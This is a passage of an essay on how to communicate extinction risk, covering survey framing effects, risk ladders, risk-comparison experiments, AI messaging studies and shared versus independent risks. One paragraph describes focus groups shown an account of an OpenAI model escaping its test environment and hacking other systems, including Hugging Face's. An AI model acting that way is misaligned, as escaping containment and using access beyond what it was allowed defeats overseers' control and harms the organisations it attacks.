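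Both the format and the examples therefore probably contributed to the drop in the Institute's surveys, although these experiments can't show how much of the factor of 750,000 came from each. The experiments also give a reason to doubt that examples help people express what they really think. If examples helped, people's estimates after seeing the comparison risks should have agreed better with their ratings on other scales, but Persoskie and Downs found no evidence of this.

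The researchers knew how often the hazards occurred, so they could call some participants' answers overestimates. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for extinction. This matters because a familiar example can change an estimate, as Karger showed in the interview with Luisa Rodriguez and Harris. He asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning, about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal allergies were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was about 1 in 50,000.

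The example helped Rodriguez because she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, and because the two risks happen to be of similar size. Neither condition holds for extinction. A respondent can't use the number of lightning deaths to judge whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, so if lightning changes the respondent's estimate, it probably does so by suggesting what sort of number to give.

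### Whether experts' estimates are as fragile

The public's first estimates were close to the experts', but their later ones were much lower. People often cite the median AI expert's estimate of a few per cent as a reason to take the risk seriously. A commenter on the announcement asked whether a different question would have lowered that estimate too, perhaps to 1 in 50,000.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, giving a personal view, replied that the staff had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but not much about this one, and that its size had surprised them. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views about these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

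The commenter agreed but pointed out that the public's estimate fell by almost six orders of magnitude, so the other groups' estimates could fall by less and still fall a long way. If the superforecasters' estimates fell by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the employee would be right, but the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would be about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' about 1 in 330,000. The well-known disagreement between the two groups would have almost disappeared.

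The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The small near-term numbers are some evidence that the experts weren't simply choosing from the range that percentages suggest. But the public also gave small numbers for the near future, and its estimates for 2100 still fell sharply.

The tournament participants also had examples of a kind, because the background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. The AI experts' median was 6% in their first, private forecasts and 3% at the end. The superforecasters had the same material, and their median went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' forecasts look like anchoring, but if the list did influence people, it influenced the two groups very differently. It's also possible that many experts already knew these estimates and agreed with them for good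 reasons.

The employee's reply is plausible, and people who had debated extinction for months probably would not change their estimates by a factor of 750,000 after reading about lightning. But as of Karger's September 2024 interview, the Institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, the tournament's percentages are best treated as answers to one version of the question, and another version might have produced lower ones. This uncertainty is in addition to the disagreement among the forecasters.

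### Better ways to ask

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the Institute, Avital Morris (2023) explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is when someone asks them to think about it. Asking can therefore create the error. The post describes the Institute's plans to test whether good forecasters contradict themselves when they judge such events, and whether they judge accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. The Institute was also considering giving people a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and asking only whether their own estimate is higher or lower.

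Morris also describes an argument made by some advocates of the precautionary principle, that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a catastrophe with the smaller estimate as if it had the larger one. Those two numbers differ by a factor of a thousand, which is much smaller than the gap between the public's two answers. But the argument assumes that forecasters are as likely to guess too low as too high, or at least that they guess too low often enough to worry about. A reader, Stan Pinsent, replied that people whose real estimate is 0.000001% are much more likely to say 0.001% than the other way round, because people rarely think about anything so unlikely.

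By the time of Karger's interview, his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on events with known probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that the finding might not hold up. Such experiments can find the best way to ask about falling fridges and lightning, but the same method may not be best for extinction, because people can at least imagine how often fridges fall on someone.

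Pinsent suggested that a researcher could instead ask first for the order of magnitude, for example whether the chance is more or less than 1%, and then narrow it down. Or she could show people what their answers imply and let them change their minds. This second method would suit the Institute's public sample particularly well. An answer of 5% implies that human extinction by 2100 is 15,000 times as likely as the respondent's own death from lightning, while an answer of 1 in 15 million implies that it is one-fiftieth as likely. A person who gave both answers would have to decide which she believes, and her choice would be more informative than either number.

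People may imagine the wrong event even when a question is carefully worded. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so more than 99.9999% of today's population would have to disappear. Vasco Grilo, another reader of the post, suspected that many forecasters were thinking of disasters that kill 99% or 99.99%. A disaster that killed 99.99% would leave about 800,000 survivors. Grilo suggested asking about several sizes of disaster in turn, which might make forecasters notice the difference.

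### "1 in 20" and "5%"

Format also affects people who are only reading a probability. Stefania Pighin and colleagues studied the *1-in-X effect*, in which a chance written as "1 in X" seems greater than the same chance written with a larger numerator. A 2021 study, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, compared four formats and found the same pattern. The same risk seemed smallest as a percentage. Perceived risk was 11 percentage points higher when the risk was written as "x in 100", 13 points higher as "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x".

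Researchers usually attribute part of this pattern to *denominator neglect*, the tendency to pay more attention to the first number in a ratio than to the second. "50 in 1,000" seems like more than "5 in 100" because 50 is more than 5. But this doesn't explain why "1 in 20" seems largest of all, since its first number is the smallest. Perhaps "one" makes readers picture a particular person, who could be them.

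People sometimes do pay attention to the denominator. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, told participants about health threats and gave them the probability of being affected. Participants thought they were less likely to be affected when more people were exposed to the threat, even though the stated probability was the same. A second experiment found the same effect with a lottery. The participants seem to have felt safer in a crowd. The same feeling might make extinction seem less of a personal danger, because it threatens everyone. That would be an especially bad reason for comfort, since a catastrophe that kills everyone can't strike somebody else instead.

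The 1-in-X effect could be consistent with the Institute's surveys, even though people in those surveys gave far lower probabilities in that format. If 1 in 1,000 feels like a bigger risk than 0.1%, someone who feels that extinction is very unlikely will need a larger X to express that. But the effect is much too small to explain a drop by a factor of 750,000. It may also be weaker for rarer events, since the gap between the formats already seemed to be narrowing at 0.1%, the lowest risk the COVID-19 study tested.

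Writers sometimes prefer frequencies because readers can picture them. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, accepts both frequencies and percentages but warns against sentences like "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because they don't specify the group. It recommends saying that every year 10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes. Writers can't restate extinction risk as a share of a group in this way, because there is only one humanity. A hurried reader might take "a 1 in 20 chance of extinction" to mean that one person in twenty will die, which would leave more than seven billion people alive.

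### Where a risk sits on a ladder

A *risk ladder* is a chart that ranks risks by size, with the lowest at the bottom. Public agencies use ladders for hazards measured in units that mean little to most people. IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder* shows one for radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. The ladder lists radon levels in picocuries per litre beside the number of cigarettes a day that would carry a similar risk of fatal cancer. IMI PROTECT notes that smokers and non-smokers may understand the cigarette comparison differently.

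Whoever designs a risk ladder decides where it begins and ends, and so how high up any given risk appears. *High Risk or Low* (Sandman, Weinstein and Miller, 1994) reports two experiments that tested whether this matters. Homeowners in New Jersey imagined that a test had found a certain level of radon or asbestos in their homes, read a brochure with a risk ladder, and then answered questions about how threatened they felt and whether they would do anything about it. The same level appeared a quarter of the way up the ladder for some homeowners and three-quarters of the way up for others.

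The homeowners' position on the ladder significantly affected how threatened they felt in both experiments, but it affected what they intended to do in only one. A higher assigned risk also made them feel more threatened and more inclined to act. The size of the number in the test result didn't matter. Asbestos at 450 fibres per cubic foot caused no more concern than roughly the same concentration written as 15 fibres per litre, although denominator neglect might suggest that the larger number would alarm people more. Perhaps the ladder gave the homeowners a better basis for judging the risk than an unfamiliar unit did.

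### One probability on four ladders

The public's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 will probably seem larger if it is written as "1 in 20". Its place on a ladder depends on the top and bottom rungs and the spacing between them. On the first two ladders below, equal distances represent equal increases in probability. On the other two, each equal step up multiplies the probability by the same amount, which designers need to fit very rare and very common events on one chart.

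| Spacing | Bottom rung | Top rung | Position of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal increases | 0 | 1 in 5 | 25% of the way up |
| Equal increases | 0 | 1 in 15 | 75% of the way up |
| Equal multiples | 1 in 100 (fatal car accident) | 1 in 2 (coin toss) | 41% of the way up |
| Equal multiples | 1 in 10 million (newborn becomes president) | 1 in 2 (coin toss) | 85% of the way up |

The first two ladders put 5% in the same two positions that Sandman and colleagues tested. Readers would probably find it more threatening on the second, even though every number on both ladders is correct. The effect might be weaker for extinction than for radon, because people may already have feelings about the end of the world that a chart won't change. It might be stronger, because a homeowner can look up the recommended limit for radon, but nobody has published an acceptable level of extinction risk.

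The last ladder covers the range of the three events quoted from the Institute's second survey. Lightning would be about 23% of the way up, far below a 5% chance of extinction. Rare events on a ladder should therefore make a stated 5% look larger, although in the survey they were part of the change that made people's own estimates much smaller. The same list of familiar risks could lower the estimates people give when asked, but make a risk seem larger when someone explains it to them.

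## When comparisons persuade and when they backfire

Leigh compares catastrophe with car crashes to make people worry more. In the 1970s, people who thought the public was too afraid of nuclear power and chemicals used the same kind of comparison to reduce that fear. Most experiments on whether risk comparisons persuade grew out of that effort, so they test whether comparisons reassure people far more often than whether they alarm them.

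### Cigarettes, peanut butter and reactors

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. A table in its summary put an American's chance of dying in a given year at 1 in 4,000 from a car accident, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from a reactor accident. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in 1979, after reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

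That year the physicist Richard Wilson put everyday dangers on a common scale by working out how much of each adds one in a million to a person's chance of dying. His list, reproduced in the lecture slide *Risks That Increase Probability of Death by One in a Million*, includes smoking 1.4 cigarettes, travelling 300 miles by car, eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter (which can contain aflatoxin, a carcinogen) and living within five miles of a nuclear reactor for 50 years. On these figures, living that close to a reactor carries the same risk from an accident as driving an extra six miles a year.

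In *Catalog of risks*, Cohen and Lee (1979) converted risks into lost life expectancy, the chance of dying multiplied by the years of life a death would take away. A one-in-a-million chance of losing forty years is an average loss of 21 minutes. In *Reactor Accident Risks in Perspective*, the physicist Bernard Cohen used this method to put the loss from American reactor accidents at 15 minutes, compared with 3 days for gas, 5 for oil and 13 for coal. The method can also make a risk look large, as when it turned the 23-year-old's 3.7% chance of dying from AI into a loss of a year and a half.

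Such comparisons had critics from the start. When Lord Rothschild, a British scientist and government adviser, recommended them in a BBC address in 1978, an editorial in *Nature* called them "the kindergarten of risk", as Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) recall in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*

### The 1988 ranking

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, commissioned the manual *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) to help plant managers explain air pollution to their neighbours. Sandman later wrote that the association had most wanted tables of risks to compare, and that he and his co-authors wrote the rest of the manual to soften those tables.

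The manual sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks, according to how likely people are to accept them.

| Rank | What the manager compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The same risk at two times; the risk and an official standard; different estimates of the same risk | The risk is 40% lower than before the plant installed new filters |
| 2 | Acting and not acting; two solutions to one problem; the same risk in two places | Burning the waste or burying it |
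| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source of a harm and all its sources | The plant would raise a town's yearly lung cancers from 500 to 500.15 |
| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; risks to workers and to neighbours; two risks from one plant; two causes of one disease | The plant causes less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 (worst) | Unrelated risks | The plant is less dangerous than the drive to this meeting |

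The manual warns that someone who hears the comparison with driving to the meeting is likely to think the speaker is also claiming that people should accept any risk smaller than one they already take, and that people who drive have given up the right to object to the plant. Neither claim follows from the numbers, and both would annoy someone who came to object.

Leigh's comparison with car crashes belongs in the manual's bottom rank because the two risks are unrelated. Ord's estimates of existential risk, 1% for the twentieth century and 17% for this one, belong in the top rank because they describe the same risk at two times. But the manual's main objection to comparing unrelated risks hardly applies to Leigh, who isn't asking anyone to accept a risk.

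### Testing the ranking

The manual based its ranking on experience. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested the ranking by asking four diverse groups to judge the manual's 14 examples. Participants imagined that a friend who managed a chemical plant in another town was about to explain its risks to the residents. They rated each example on seven measures, including how clear and reassuring it was and whether the friend should use it.

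Their judgements had no correlation with the manual's ranking. Comparisons of unrelated risks, which should have done worst, did relatively well.

Slovic and Covello, two of the manual's three authors, replied with Nancy Kraus. They accepted that critics might have been too hard on unrelated comparisons, but pointed out that Roth and colleagues had tested only one scenario, in which nobody was angry. The example of an unrelated comparison was also unusually modest. It was explicitly offered only to put the risk in context, so it didn't imply that the residents ought to accept the risk.

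Slovic and colleagues then described their own experiment, in which 117 people recruited through a newspaper advertisement acted as jurors in a case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors learned that three years at the school added 0.23 in a million to a student's lifetime risk of death. On Wilson's scale, that is about the risk from smoking a third of a cigarette.

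Some jurors also saw a table that put asbestos last, below smoking, diet soft drinks, chest X-rays, peanut butter and living in a brick house. The table came with a statement from the company's expert, who said he would happily send his own family to the school. A third group saw all this and then read a reply from the school's expert.

| What jurors saw | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
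|---|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The estimate and the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The estimate, the comparisons and the reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons made the risk seem much smaller, but the reply from the school's expert completely reversed this effect, even though he conceded that the risk might be very low. He mainly argued that the risk was unacceptable even if small, because it brought no benefit and the children at the school hadn't chosen to take it. Neither reason implies that the risk is high, but the jurors' ratings of how high it was went back up. Part of the increase may have been sensible, because he also warned that exposure could be much higher during repairs.

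He missed a simpler objection. The table gave "lifetime risks" and put the risk of eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day at 11 in a million. On Wilson's figures, that much peanut butter carries a risk of about 37 in a million every year, or 2,600 in a million over seventy years. Either the two estimates were very different, or the table mixed lifetime risks with a risk for a much shorter period.

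### Angry neighbours

If anger makes people reject unrelated comparisons, the manual's ranking should work better in a conflict. In *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003), Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency, tested this on over 200 residents of the state. He repeated the original scenario and added one in which the factory was in the participant's own town, its safety was in dispute and the manager was a stranger. The ranking failed in both scenarios, even among people who said the scenario made them angry. Participants disagreed so much that no single ranking could have suited most of them.

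Johnson next tested whether people resent being told what to accept. In *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004), 303 residents read comparisons, some of which ended with the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." The sentence didn't lower their ratings of the comparisons. People who hadn't read it were just as likely to think the manager was trying to persuade them to accept the risk. But the comparisons didn't significantly reduce people's estimates of the risk.

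Johnson also repeated the asbestos trial. His official summary, *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003), reports similar but smaller effects. The criticism lost most or all of its effect if the company's expert had already raised and answered the likely objections. But jurors' existing beliefs, such as whether any exposure to a carcinogen eventually causes cancer, mattered much more than the comparisons or the criticism.

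The manual did get some support from two focus groups with 22 people in total. Without prompting, they said they disliked comparisons of industrial pollution with smoking or driving. They wanted comparisons that would help with their own decisions, such as whether to drink tap water or bottled water. Perhaps people tolerate an unrelated comparison when they read it alone, but resent it when someone says it to them in a room full of people. That would explain why the manual, which advised managers on how to face their neighbours, predicted more hostility than the questionnaires found. Johnson considers this possible but describes the evidence as scanty.

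Even the manual's top-ranked comparisons don't reliably reassure people. Johnson and Chess (2003), in *How Reassuring are Risk Comparisons to Pollution Standards and Emission Limits?*, found that perhaps half of people living within a mile of an industrial site were reassured to learn that pollution was below an official limit.

### Vaccines and road deaths

The largest recent test involved a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine with a very small risk of serious blood clots. In *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 8,998 adults in the US and the UK to see this risk alone, beside the risk of dying in a road accident, or beside the risk of dying of COVID-19. Some people in each group also saw the words "very low risk".

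About 65% of the control group said they would take the vaccine. The comparison with road deaths raised that share by 2.4 percentage points, and the label by 3.0 points. The comparison with COVID-19 showed no clear benefit. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the manual, because road deaths have nothing to do with vaccines, whereas people who refuse the vaccine risk COVID-19.

The result for road deaths was barely statistically significant, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly five points. It is also based on what people said they would do about an imaginary vaccine. Still, a large randomised trial found that an unrelated comparison helped somewhat, and that three plain words helped about as much.

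### Dread and outrage

To find out why people reject comparisons whose numbers are right, Slovic and his colleagues asked participants to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as whether people choose to face them and how soon the harm appears. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. *Dread* combines lack of control, the potential to kill many people at once, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood, and slow to do harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

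Many of Sandman's *outrage factors* are the same, but he adds features of the people in charge, such as whether they are trustworthy and respond to complaints. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, he compares a hazard that kills 50 people a year across the country with one that has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both kill 50 people a year on average, but he expects the public to tolerate the scattered deaths and not the threat to the neighbourhood.

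One view is that this is simply a mistake. Cohen called it irrational to think about risks without considering probabilities, and wrote that "the public does not understand probability." The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff disagreed in *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a committee of the US National Research Council. He wrote that few controversies about a risk are only about its size. People may really be arguing about who gets the benefits or who has the power to decide.

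Slovic's research supports Fischhoff. When he and his colleagues asked ordinary people how many deaths various hazards cause each year, their answers roughly matched the statistics. But when the researchers asked how *risky* the same hazards were, ordinary people's answers depended more on things like dread, while experts' answers stayed close to the number of deaths. So someone who calls nuclear power riskier than driving doesn't necessarily believe that it kills more people, and telling her how many people die on the roads won't change her mind.

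Some outrage factors are good reasons to object to a risk. Unlike a mountaineer, who accepts danger for something she wants, a child in a school with asbestos gets nothing in return. Distrust can even be a good reason to think a risk is larger. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues had people read invented news stories about public meetings. Readers rated the risk higher when the story described distrust and controversy, although the information about the risk was the same. This can be a reasonable inference, because people living near a hazard often depend on officials for their figures, and officials who ignore questions may also be ignoring a danger.

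Other outrage factors are harder to defend. Sandman says that a child visiting a friend is in more danger if the friend's parents have a swimming pool than if they have a gun, but that many American parents worry much more about the gun. Drowning is no better than being shot, and the child has no more control over it. These parents would protect their children better if they gave more weight to the numbers.

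A comparison of probabilities can therefore correct a mistake about probability, but it can't answer an objection about fairness or consent. Sandman takes this into account in *How to Do Risk Comparisons* (2004), where he recommends admitting how the target risk is worse than the yardstick, and choosing one yardstick smaller than the target and another larger. For example, an American who accepts Ord's estimate is more likely to experience an existential catastrophe than to die in a car crash, but less likely to experience one than to die of heart disease.

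### Why extinction numbers don't move people

An existential catastrophe should cause plenty of outrage, since it is unfamiliar, memorable and as deadly as a disaster can be. Yet in 2016, when headlines were claiming that extinction was more likely than a fatal car crash, Sandman observed that most people act as if they are more worried about the crash, and he gave five reasons for this.

People may be so frightened that they go into denial, and a more alarming number will then make things worse. They may feel that nothing they do would help. They may not feel responsible, because preventing a nuclear war isn't anyone's job the way driving safely is a driver's job. They may treat a very unlikely event as impossible. Or they may dislike the proposed precautions more than the danger, like the Americans who feared Soviet domination more than nuclear war.

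Most of this comes from Sandman's forty years as a consultant, not from experiments on extinction. He supports his claim about denial with examples, such as women too afraid of breast cancer to check for lumps. Denial is hard to test for because someone in denial and someone who doesn't care may behave the same way. Futility is a well-established idea in psychology, and it is why the young man who calculated his chance of dying from AI saw no selfish reason to work on the problem. Sandman's point about responsibility is plausible, but he gives no data for it.

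He cites research by Daniel Kahneman and others to support the claim that people round tiny probabilities down to zero. That may explain why few people worry about asteroids, but it poorly explains attitudes to AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Their own surveys suggest the problem is instead that people rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment.

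Sandman's broader claim is that people mostly think a risk is serious because they are upset, and only rarely get upset because they think it is serious. The invented news stories support the first part, since distrust raised perceived risk. The weak effects in most of Johnson's experiments fit the second. But the first asbestos trial is a counterexample, because a table of numbers and a few words from an expert almost halved the share of guilty verdicts.

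Sandman also thinks that people who are torn between how awful a risk is and how unlikely it is dwell on whichever side they hear less about. To alarm them, he would say, "Even though it's really awful, look how unlikely it is," and let them reply that it is still awful. Leigh does the opposite by stressing how likely the catastrophe is. Sandman offers no experimental evidence for his advice, but it would be easy to test.

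### Messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall, but came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

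This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. The lowest-ranked message may still persuade people who hear it on its own. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover, but they didn't test these explanations. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, which they attribute to living memories of the Second World War.

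A randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* discusses the trial.

Messages about extinction can still change people's views. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk from AI all raised support for regulation compared with a control group. The hopeful message raised support the most, partly because it made people think that regulation would work, although the fearful one raised perceived risk the most. This result fits Sandman's point about futility better than any evidence in his own essay does.

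Studies without a control group are harder to interpret. Noah Wilson, who advocates public outreach on AI safety, ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, but they may have guessed what answer the researcher wanted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. People who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical of the public.

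An account of a real incident can also persuade people. In July 2026, the research firm Engagious recorded how liberal and conservative focus groups reacted to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

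The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. But the result fits the 1988 manual, which lists a history of accidents among the things that make people more concerned about a risk. It also suggests that an example of AI escaping human control can show people how the catastrophe might start, which a comparison with car crashes can't do. In the July round, participants supported the six policies the firm described whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people of a particular probability.

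None of these studies isolated the effect of comparing extinction with an everyday risk. The closest evidence is the vaccine trial, where the comparison with road deaths changed willingness by 2.4 points. If a comparison with car crashes had an equally small effect on support for preventing extinction, a researcher would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

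## Equal probabilities, unequal losses

Suppose a woman is as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. If she cares only about her own survival, she has equal reason to fear both. But a crash kills a few people, while extinction kills everyone, and comparing the two probabilities leaves out that difference.

### Independent and shared risks

Road deaths are roughly *independent*, because a crash in one city hardly affects whether a driver in another city crashes. Extinction is a *shared* risk, which affects either everyone or no one. In a country of a million people, each person could have a 1% chance of dying this year under either kind of risk. The million risks might be independent, or they might all come from a single event that has a 1% chance of happening and would kill the whole population.

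| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 100 | About 99,500 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 1 in 10^4,365 | 99% |
| Chance that everyone dies | 1 in 10^2,000,000 | 1% |

The standard deviation measures how much the death toll typically differs from its average. For N people who each have a chance p of dying, it is √(Np(1 - p)) if the risks are independent and N√(p(1 - p)) if they are shared. The second is larger by a factor of √N, which is a thousand for a million people. If each of them has a 1% chance of dying, the expected death toll is 10,000 in both cases. With independent risks, the toll will almost certainly be between 9,600 and 10,400. With the shared risk, it will be either zero or a million.

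Everyday risks aren't perfectly independent, because bad weather or a recession affects many drivers at once. The number of audits also depends on how many staff the IRS has. The agency closed about 8,000 fewer audits in fiscal 2025 than in 2024, a far larger drop than chance would explain if each return's risk of audit were independent. But the drop was less than 2%, so the total was still nearly constant.

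Insurance depends on risks being largely independent. Suppose an insurer in the imaginary country promises $100,000 to the family of anyone who dies. With independent risks, it expects to pay $1 billion a year. If it charges everyone $1,040 instead of $1,000, it will almost never run short. With the shared risk, the same premium brings in $1.04 billion a year, but the insurer will one day owe $100 billion. If the event struck only this country, insurers elsewhere could cover the loss. If it struck the whole world, nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

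How much we can learn from experience also depends on whether the risk is independent or shared. When risks are independent, one year's deaths are enough to estimate the risk to within about 2%. When the risk is shared, we have to rely on years without a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would settle the question too late, and one such year tells us almost nothing. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 37% chance of getting through a hundred years without a catastrophe. It would take about 300 such years to be reasonably confident that the risk is lower than 1%.

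Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use this difference in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* to answer people who say that we can't avoid every danger because even crossing the road is risky. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic and dies doesn't cause other people to make the same mistake. If anything, they become more careful, whereas a mistake that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it.

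### Fifty deaths a year

Peter Sandman's two hazards in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Hazard A kills 50 people a year across the country, and Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within a decade. Each kills 500 people on average over ten years, but Sandman expects people to accept only A.

People might reject Hazard B simply because it is unfair. In a country of 320 million, Hazard A gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 6.4 million, while someone in the neighbourhood threatened by B has a yearly risk of about 1%. A Hazard C without this unfairness would have a 1% chance each year of killing 5,000 people drawn at random from the whole country, all on the same day. Each person's risk from C is the same as from A. Anyone who still prefers A has what economists call *catastrophe aversion*, a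 preference for a narrower spread of possible death tolls when the average is the same.

There is a good case for treating A and C alike. Nobody has a selfish reason to prefer either, and a death is no worse for the person who dies if others die on the same day. A government that gives extra weight to catastrophes will also save fewer lives in the long run. Suppose it often has to choose between removing a hazard like C that kills 500 people on average and one like A that kills 600. If it always removes the first, an average of 100 more people will die each time than if it had removed the second.

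Someone could even prefer C, because it has a 90% chance of killing nobody, while A is certain to kill hundreds. Catastrophe aversion may be less common than Sandman's example suggests. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies of people's attitudes to risks of this kind and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

The case for treating the two hazards differently is that 5,000 deaths at once can do more harm than the same number spread over time. Hospitals that can cope with one casualty a week would be overwhelmed by 5,000 in a day. If B happens, the community loses a school, local businesses and many whole families, which is a loss beyond the 5,000 individual deaths. With Hazard A, investigators can also study the first year's deaths and prevent some of the next year's.

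For hazards of this size, someone could adjust for these by adding the extra harm to the expected loss, and go on comparing averages. But the argument about the long run holds only if there are more choices to come. A government that loses 5,000 people can go on making choices, so its good and bad luck will tend to even out. After extinction, there would be no later choices to offset the loss.

Unfairness, however, is a much weaker objection to extinction than to Hazard B, since extinction threatens everyone. Spreading a risk more fairly can also make a catastrophe more likely. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an earthquake that threatens three buildings. A planner can protect two of them completely, so that exactly one collapses, or spread the protection evenly, so that each has a one in three chance of collapsing. The second plan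 is fairer, and the expected number of collapses is still one. But if the buildings' risks are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least two will collapse. If the same shock would bring down all three, there is a 33% chance of losing them all.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that this conflict is unavoidable for independent risks, because sharing a fixed total of risk more equally always widens the spread of possible losses. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich note in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017) that this has limited relevance to real catastrophes, because their risks are rarely independent. Hazard B, for instance, is both less fair and more catastrophic than A. Blanchet and colleagues prove that in Keeney's model, a planner who doesn't know how the risks are related is always more uncertain about the total under a fairer plan.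 So even someone who knows every person's probability of dying may have little idea how many people will die.

### One in 50 million, times six billion

A probability small enough for one person to ignore can matter when the whole world shares the risk. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its new particle collider, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. One group also used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years of operation was below 1 in 50 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound".

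The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this bound by the world's population, which was then about six billion:

6,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent accepts that a 1 in 50 million risk of death doesn't trouble most people, and compares it with an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. (This overstates the shark risk, since it would mean about six deaths a year in the United States, which usually has one or two at most.) But he doubts that the collider would have got permission to run if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. He argues that the small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as that certainty, because society is normally averse to risk and because the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as the death of one.

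Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on collider safety at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who rejects the calculation has to say where it goes wrong. They could deny that six billion deaths are six billion times as bad as one, though it is hard to see why each additional death should matter less. Or they could say that people should ignore probabilities as small as 1 in 50 million.

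That second answer runs into trouble if people take the risk repeatedly. The group that calculated the bound also wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years. If each run carried a risk of 1 in 50 million, the chance of a catastrophe at some point would be

1 - (1 - 1/50,000,000)^50,000,000 = 63%

Someone who ignored the risk each time because it was so small would therefore probably destroy the world.

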